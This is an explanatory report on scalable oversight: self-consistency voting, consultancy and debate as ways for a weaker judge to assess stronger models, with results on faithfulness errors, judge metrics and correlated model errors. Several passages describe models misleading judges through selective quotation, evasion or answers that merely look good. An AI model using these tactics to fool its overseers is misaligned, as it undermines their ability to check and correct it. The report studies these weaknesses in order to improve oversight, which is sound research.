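# Self-consistency, debate and consultancy as ways to judge the answers of AI models

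## What does it mean to oversee a model's answers, and what is factual consistency?

Large language models answer questions, summarise documents and write code, and somebody has to decide whether the results are right. This is called overseeing the model's answers, and whoever does it is the judge, who may be a person or another model. Often the judge knows less than the model or is worse at the task. The search for methods that still let such a judge supervise the model is called scalable oversight.

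### Why models need verdicts, and why verdicts get harder

Developers need verdicts first of all for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often score an answer by checking it against a known solution. *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out that medicine and most of science have no such check. Developers in these fields increasingly ask a judge model to mark each answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. If the judge approves of a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

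Developers also need a judge's verdicts to evaluate models, because they compare two models by counting how often each one fails. Anyone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer is also acting as a judge, usually of a single model.

Oversight gets harder as models become more capable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes how, once a model's abilities pass those of the people rating it, unreliable ratings begin to reward answers that only look good. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that human feedback can keep steering models only if it stays accurate on tasks where the models match or exceed experts. Volume is a separate problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*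 (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the amount of code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand. "Scalable oversight" can refer to either problem, so Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" for the one that concerns ability. Here, "scalable oversight" always means a judge overseeing a more knowledgeable or more capable model.

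This report covers three methods of judging a model's answers. In self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge for an answer. The model may have chosen that answer itself (open consultancy) or received it from the experimenter, in which case it is wrong half the time (assigned consultancy). In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or for and against one answer, and a separate judge decides. The natural baseline is direct answering, where the judge decides alone. Almost everything known about consultancy and debate as forms of oversight comes from experiments. Bodkin and colleagues reported in October 2026 that they had found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

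### Supported by the source, or true of the world

Suppose a clinical trial enrolled 240 patients and, according to its report, pain fell only in the high-dose group. A model summarises the report in one sentence: "The drug reduced pain in the trial's 240 patients." This sentence is fluent, its number is correct and its main words could all come from the report, but it is wrong because it attributes the benefit to all the patients, when only some of them had it.

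The mistake is one of factual consistency, also called faithfulness. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) adopts the definition that a text is factually consistent with a source document if the source supports every piece of information in the text. Factuality is a different property. A claim is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. People use the word "hallucination" for failures of both kinds, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

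A summary can be true without being consistent with its source, or the reverse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage saying that water is odorless would be true but unfaithful. Similarly, if the trial's investigators later discovered a coding error and found that pain had fallen in every group, the one-sentence summary would turn out to be true but would still be inconsistent with the report. A summary that repeated the erroneous report would be consistent but false.

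Much of the vocabulary now used for this distinction comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They call an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic when it adds material the source does not contain. The trial summary contains an intrinsic error. If it had said that regulators approved the drug last year, and the report did not mention approval, the addition would be extrinsic and possibly true. Their annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by journalists and by four models of the time. Most of the unsupported material was extrinsic, and over 90% of that was false.

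Whether a true addition should count against a summary depends on what the summary is for. Journalists add context on purpose. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) objects to checking summaries against the source alone because this penalises human writers for adding such context more than it penalises models for making things up. But for a doctor who wants to know what one trial found, even a true addition is unhelpful because it looks like one of the trial's findings.

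Even a strong judge model can give many wrong verdicts if it applies the wrong criterion. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two criteria. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support, even if the reference is merely silent on it. Under the factual criterion, an answer fails only if one of its claims contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. The researchers collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, had a person label each for factual correctness, and then had seven judge models do the same under different instructions. With faithfulness-style instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the roughly 500 correct answers. Instructions that distinguished claims missing from the reference from claims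 that contradict it reduced this to 76, but missed errors rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 84 under the faithfulness-style instructions, and with the clearer ones the two models made about the same number of errors.

Some cases have no clear verdict under either criterion. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, call a summary ambiguous when it has several correct readings and the source supports one of them but not another. A defender of the trial summary could argue that the sentence might mean only that average pain fell across all 240 patients, which is true if pain fell in the high-dose group and stayed level elsewhere. Most readers would take it to mean that patients across the trial got better, and the report contradicts that reading. But the defence has some merit, and a judge may well hear it from a model assigned to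 defend the summary.

Errors of this kind are common. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals, such as a result about the study's participants restated as a general truth. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not reduce overgeneralisation and may have increased it.

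Newer models show the same tendency. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, drafts by GPT and Gemini repeatedly presented modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined 1,800 model-written summaries of clinical trials and found that automated metrics were worst at detecting the failure with the most serious clinical consequences.

### What a judge can be missing

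A judge might wave the trial summary through for quite different reasons, and "lack of expertise" could describe any of them.

The judge may not have the report, and then even a skilled judge can't tell that the benefit stopped at the high-dose group. When the models can read something that the judge cannot, there is an information gap between them. Experimenters can create this gap by hiding a text from the judge. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the arguing models see an article, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the passages the models quote, with a tool to confirm that the quotations are genuine. The gap also occurs outside experiments, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the source.

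The judge may instead have both texts open and miss the word "only". This is an ability gap, because the judge sees the same material as the models but is worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues consider this case more important in the long run, because they expect future systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. An experiment that only hides a text from the judge is weak evidence about a judge who has the text but cannot follow it.

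A careful reader who has the report may still lack knowledge of the field. They may not know what a dose group is, or may not realise that the 240 patients include people who received a low dose or a placebo. Bao and colleagues met this problem in a pilot for their benchmark. Most of their annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations and all of them had the source passages, but they could not handle the sports articles because they did not know the terminology of European sports. Researchers usually count this lack of knowledge as part of the ability gap, but it needs a different remedy. Somebody has to explain the term, because a second, slower reading will not help. Field knowledge can also mislead a reader. A pain specialist who knows from other trials that low doses work may approve the summary as true, and so judge its factuality when the task was to judge its consistency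 with the report.

### How to score a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 900 of 1,000 summaries are sound, a judge who approves all of them without reading any scores 90% but catches none of the 100 bad ones.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the judge's accuracy on sound items and on unsound ones. The judge who approves everything scores 100% on the sound items and 0% on the unsound ones, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Many papers instead use macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of items the judge put in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the judge put there. The judge who approves everything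 gets an F1 score of 0.95 for the sound class and 0 for the unsound one, so the macro-F1 is about 0.47.

The choice of measure can determine which judge scores higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges who looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. For comparison, the last row of the table adds a judge who flags nothing.

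| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Sound responses wrongly flagged (of 917) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 0.68 | 81% |
| B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 0.71 | 75% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 92% | 0.48 | 50% |

The useless judge has the highest accuracy. It does not rank first on macro-F1, but B still scores higher than A on that measure because precision, and therefore F1, changes with the proportion of bad items in the test set, whereas balanced accuracy does not.

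Collot and colleagues also give a practical argument for balanced accuracy. When a judge compares two models' failure rates, the difference it reports is, on average, the true difference multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). Suppose one model writes bad summaries 10% of the time and another 20%. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 75% will report a gap of about 5 points instead of 10, and a judge at 50% will report none. Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when the test set has equal numbers of both classes, and it also works well enough when the judge picks between one right and one wrong answer, as in many debate experiments.

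A judge who also states a degree of confidence can be scored on calibration, the match between confidence and success. About 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct. A common way to measure the mismatch is to sort verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. A bin labelled 42% in which 39% of the verdicts are correct has a gap of 3 percentage points. Calibration matters for oversight because it lets people use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to check.

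### Testing with answers that only the experimenter knows

All these scores require someone to know the right answers, but scalable oversight is difficult because the judge does not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the method being tested to try to get reliable work from the model, without help from the experts. The experts then mark the result, which shows whether the method produces correct answers or only ones that convince non-experts.

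Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version in which participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, in fields that most participants didn't know well enough. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY dataset, so they had the text but not enough time to read it all.

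| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best set-up | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did better by talking with the model than either they or the model did alone. The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers had excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which isn't possible in real oversight. On the exam questions, accuracy improved but calibration got worse, with the average error doubling from 6 to 12 points. When the pooled vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them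 sound plausible.

The assistant in that study is long obsolete, but researchers still use the study's design. Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-experts with weaker models, which made far larger experiments affordable but left open whether people would judge the same way. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to users who describe the software they want in ordinary language and cannot check the code they get. It measures success by how close their results come to those an expert supervisor would have obtained.

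## How does self-consistency choose an answer, and when does it choose wrongly?

Self-consistency asks less of a judge than consultancy or debate, because nobody has to follow an argument. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the model's temperature above zero. A language model writes by picking each next word, or piece of a word, from many candidates with different probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable one. At zero, every run gives nearly the same answer and there is nothing to count.
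2. Put the question to the model several times in separate runs, usually with a request to reason before answering.
3. Extract the final answer from each run and ignore the reasoning.
4. Group the answers that are the same, so that "18" and "18 dollars" count together.
5. Return the answer with the most votes.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method when the usual practice was to take a single answer at temperature zero. The researchers reasoned that a hard problem often has several routes to its correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution made almost no difference (74.1%), because the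 model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. UL2, the smallest model tested, scored 0% at joining the last letters of words, both with a single answer and with 40 samples.

A program can also sample the judge instead of the model that answers. In the clinical trial example, it could ask a model ten times which patients benefited and take the most common answer, or it could show a judge model the report and the one-sentence summary ten times and take the most common verdict. Sampling the judge makes the verdict more consistent but doesn't change the summary.

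That steadiness has some value. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judge models evaluated each item three times, and the majority verdict had higher balanced accuracy than the expected value for a single run. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it beat even the best of the three runs. Switching sampling off, so that the judge always gave the same verdict, made accuracy worse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found diminishing returns from extra votes, which mostly removed random variation between runs. Voting doesn't correct an error that the judge makes in most of its runs, such as overlooking the word "only".

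### What extra votes can and cannot do

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A majority vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are right, which happens with probability 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵.

| Accuracy of one sample | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 0% |
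| 20% | 5.8% | 0% |

So voting amplifies whatever tendency the model already has. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, which is true for any one question because the model starts from scratch each time. But p differs from question to question, and an average over questions hides this variation.

A model might be right 90% of the time on 80% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Putting 76% into the formula gives an accuracy of 91% for five votes, but the actual accuracy is 80.5%. With unlimited votes it would be 80%, because the majority would be right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

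Real models show the same pattern. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised their average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%. But on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample. The averages still rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many.

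When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. A model that is right 40% of the time will almost always win a large vote if its errors are spread over six wrong answers at 10% each, but will almost always lose if they all fall on the same wrong answer. The outcome depends on whether the right answer is the model's most common one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that if it isn't, changing the number of samples can't help, because that affects only how much the result varies.

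### Counting answers written in free text

Wang and colleagues noted that their method needed answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or option letters. Extending it to free text requires a program that can recognise when two differently worded answers agree.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning. The usual test is mutual entailment, in which a second model decides whether each answer follows from the other. "Only the high-dose group improved" and "Pain fell in the high-dose patients and nobody else" pass this test and go into one group. "The high-dose group improved" goes into a separate group because it follows from either of them but does not imply them, since other patients might have improved too.

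Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over these groups. If group k has share p_k, the entropy is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. Ten samples have an entropy of 0 if they all mean the same thing and 3.3 bits, the maximum, if they all mean different things. If six samples say that only the high-dose group improved, three say that everyone did and one says that nobody did, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the original version calculates the shares from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which users of many commercial models cannot see. A simpler version, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy, uses the fraction of samples in each group, so it works with any chatbot.

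Longer texts need a different comparison, because two biographies of the same person will hardly ever mean exactly the same thing. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes a method that takes one passage, samples further passages from the same prompt, and compares each sentence of the first with the others. If the model has learned when someone was born, the date should recur. If the date is invented, the other passages will probably give different ones. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) surveys the method's versions, which compare passages by overlapping words, similarity of meaning, questions put to both texts, entailment, or prompting a language model. Prompting worked best but needed a lot of computation. The method was tested only on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, and it scored whole sentences even when a sentence mixed true and false claims.

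Both methods use variation between samples as a sign of factual error, and neither compares the answer with a source document. If a model misreads the trial report in the same way every time, its summaries will be consistent and both methods will miss the error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations.

### How much does agreement show?

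The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, so nine votes out of ten make a share of 0.9. A high share does not guarantee a correct answer, so it is risky to use the share as a measure of confidence by accepting answers with a high share and sending only the rest to a person.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's answers indicates that they are correct, using 265,000 samples, 50 per question, collected by 53 people on a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average agreement share of 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when the share was 0.8 or more, the answer was wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower agreement share and was slightly more accurate. Across all the models and prompts, the agreement share correlated only modestly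 with correctness, between 0.20 and 0.59.

These are older models, and the course members wrote their own prompts. Ding also ran a smaller check on newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average share of 0.94 and was right on 58% of the questions. When its share was at least 0.8, it was wrong 36% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose samples agreed less often, the figure was 20%. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

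Part of the agreement between samples came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The model tended to avoid option D, whichever answer was listed there. Shuffling the options between samples is a simple precaution against this.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples than the full 50 and made the same number of errors.

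### Errors that a model repeats

Voting cannot find the right answer when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these cases self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning.

They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, for such errors on factual questions about science (SciQ) and general knowledge (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even more. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) had earlier compared 26 models in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* and found that larger ones were more consistent even in their wrong answers.

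Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell wrong answers from right ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across both datasets and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

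| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best method that needed no training on errors that vary, but on errors that repeat it was about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. The other methods also did worse on repeated errors, even the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. Their drop is more informative because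 the definition doesn't guarantee it.

The researchers tested a remedy that uses evidence from a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The researchers therefore gave the first model's answer to another model, trained a second probe on that model's internal states, and combined the two probes' scores. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. In a separate comparison on answers by Qwen2.5-7B, using the large Llama model as the second model raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, while using a small Qwen model raised it to 0.836. The method requires answers already marked right or wrong and access to the models' internals, so someone using a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

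Reasoning at length before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, this probability is (4×3 + 2×1) / (6×5), or 47%. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

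This does not mean that reasoning makes a vote less accurate overall, because it also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both kinds of model. But when a vote among a reasoning model's samples is wrong, it is more likely that several samples gave the same wrong answer.

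### Errors that different models share

If one model repeats its own mistakes, we can ask several models instead. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option much more often than chance would predict, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

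The evidence closest to checking factual consistency comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers judged whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 votes.

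The panel was right on 72.0% of these items, against 71.8% for its best member. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. On a second dataset of the same kind, the best single judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. However, some of the models' errors may be defensible readings, because the correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed. The best judge also differed between datasets, so someone without labelled examples would not have known which one to pick.

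Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A more accurate second model is usually a better choice than one that is merely different. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same across 15 open-weight models, whose judgements they read from internal activity with two kinds of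 probe. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key, which is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, the two must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look like agreement on the truth.

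Results are better in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models that never saw each other's work chose among a fixed set of solutions. They did better than self-consistency on a single model, by up to 20 points on AIME competition problems, and four models with weakly correlated errors beat 32 samples from a single model. Wrong answers to such problems can be almost any number, so two models rarely arrive at the same one by accident, whereas a four-option question has only three wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no fixed options, which probably explains much of the gap between their 9.6% and the 87% on Colombian law. Their figure also counted only errors that both models repeated consistently.

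A vote cannot return an answer that none of the models gave, however weakly the models are correlated. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of problems from MATH-500, so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The estimate rests on only 17 problems. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this limit when there are three or more models, so it has to be measured directly on questions with known answers.

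### Can another rule beat the majority?

Sometimes the right answer is among the samples but is outvoted. These errors could in principle be corrected, and several groups have looked for rules that would pick out the right answer.

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) took 128 samples per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group voted for its most common answer, but the more its samples disagreed, the more of its vote it passed to groups with similar reasoning. A minority of groups could therefore outvote the majority if their samples agreed more. On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, a small gain for 128 samples per question. Picking the right answer whenever any group had voted for it would have given 44.7%.

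With several models, a rule can also use the pattern of agreement between them to estimate which ones deserve more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports that such rules consistently outperformed the majority in its experiments. Better ways of combining votes helped Kohli's panel much less. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, with the votes in each coming from a single model, and found that no way of weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority.

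Getting new evidence seems to work better than recounting the existing answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three open reasoning models, with 16 samples each. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. The researchers then generated eight further answers and replaced the majority answer if enough of these agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the result, but having the model write programs and running them helped. When at least six of the eight had to agree, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no right answers wrong. Most summaries, unlike mathematics answers, can't be checked by running a program.

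Adding answers from a more accurate model corrected more errors, up to nine per 100. But Ma and Zhang found no clear advantage in keeping the weaker model's vote over using the more accurate model alone, even when the more accurate model had only eight samples.

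## How do consultancy and debate work, and what is a fair comparison between them?

Self-consistency gives the judge a tally of sampled answers, but no arguments or new evidence. A judge who has not read the clinical trial report might learn that nine out of ten samples called the one-sentence summary accurate, but would see no passage from the report and no reason to doubt the majority. Consultancy and debate supply arguments and quotations, but they also let a model mislead the judge, because the model chooses what to quote.

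### The protocols, turn by turn

Suppose the question is whether a trial report supports the sentence "The drug reduced pain in the trial's 240 patients". The correct answer is no, because pain fell only in the high-dose group. The models have the report and the judge does not.

In assigned consultancy, the experimenter gives one model, the consultant, an answer to defend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds. A consultant assigned "yes" might open by quoting "pain fell" and "240 patients". A program would mark both quotations as verified because they match the text, and the researchers instruct the judge to trust verified quotations. The judge can then ask whether pain fell in every group. The consultant might evade the question by saying that the report presents its result as a finding of the whole trial.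 After the third round, the judge picks an answer. The researchers also run a separate consultancy with the consultant arguing "no", and they average the judge's accuracy over the two.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. A competent model would usually choose "no" here and quote the whole sentence about the high-dose group. A model that had misread the report would argue "yes", perhaps with the same two quotations as before.

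In debate, two models with access to the report defend opposing answers. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, both models write at the same time in each round and see only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The first round is therefore two opening statements. In the second, the model arguing "no" can point out that its opponent left the word "only" out of the quotation. The model arguing "yes" may retreat to the claim that average pain fell across all 240 patients, which its opponent can answer in the third round. The judge then reads the transcript and decides. In an interactive version, the judge can also comment or ask questions after each round. Debaters get 150 words per argument and consultants get 300, so over three rounds the judge reads at most 900 words of argument in either format.

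In a sequential debate the models speak one after the other, and the second can reply to the first within the same round.

Double consultancy is debate without the replies. Two models argue for opposing answers, each as if it were alone, and the judge reads both arguments. The judge could notice that one model quoted more of the sentence than the other, but neither model would point this out. If debate does better than double consultancy, the exchange between the models has helped, but if they do equally well, the benefit of debate probably came from hearing both sides.

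Assigning opposite answers forces one model to defend an error. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway, and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses proposer-critic debates, in which the second model doesn't have to oppose the first. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. The two then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches without changing position, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer. The models can both win or both lose. If the critic overlooked "only", it would endorse the trial summary, and the judge would hear two models defending the same mistake.

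| Protocol | Who argues, and for what | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Nobody | The question and possible answers, sometimes with the source |
| Assigned consultancy | One model, for an answer it was given | One side, often with replies to the judge's questions |
| Open consultancy | One model, for its own answer | One side, often with replies to the judge's questions |
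| Double consultancy | Two models, for opposing answers | Both sides, without rebuttals |
| Assigned debate | Two models, for opposing answers | Both sides, with rebuttals |
| Open debate | One model for its own answer, another against it | Both sides, with rebuttals |
| Proposer-critic debate | One model for its own answer, another for or against it | Both models' speeches, which may agree |

### Why debate might favour the truth

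*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner. After training, users can take a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

The argument for debate is that each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, because one's win is the other's loss. A consultant has no opponent, so if it quotes a passage misleadingly, nobody has a reason to supply the rest. Debate as originally proposed also lets both debaters give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one of them the false answer because they want to know whether an honest debater can beat a liar. If it can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training that finds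 the best strategy should produce honest models.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make a false answer fit everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one place where it does not fit. In the trial summary, the opponent needs to point to only one word. Irving and colleagues would also let a debater win by refuting a single point. In debating contests, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can establish whether the claim holds in a given setting.

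The judge must also recognise a refutation. Debate is supposed to make this easier by narrowing the dispute until little is left to judge. In an example from Irving and colleagues about choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument and has to assess only its last point, instead of everything relevant to the two places.

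In a mathematical version of the argument, a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. This judge can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking one proposed solution. Watching a perfectly played debate lets it solve problems in the class PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

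For example, a judge can use a debate to check a claimed count of the prime numbers below a billion without counting them all. The debater splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, and the two must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too. The opponent says which, the debater splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and test that number.

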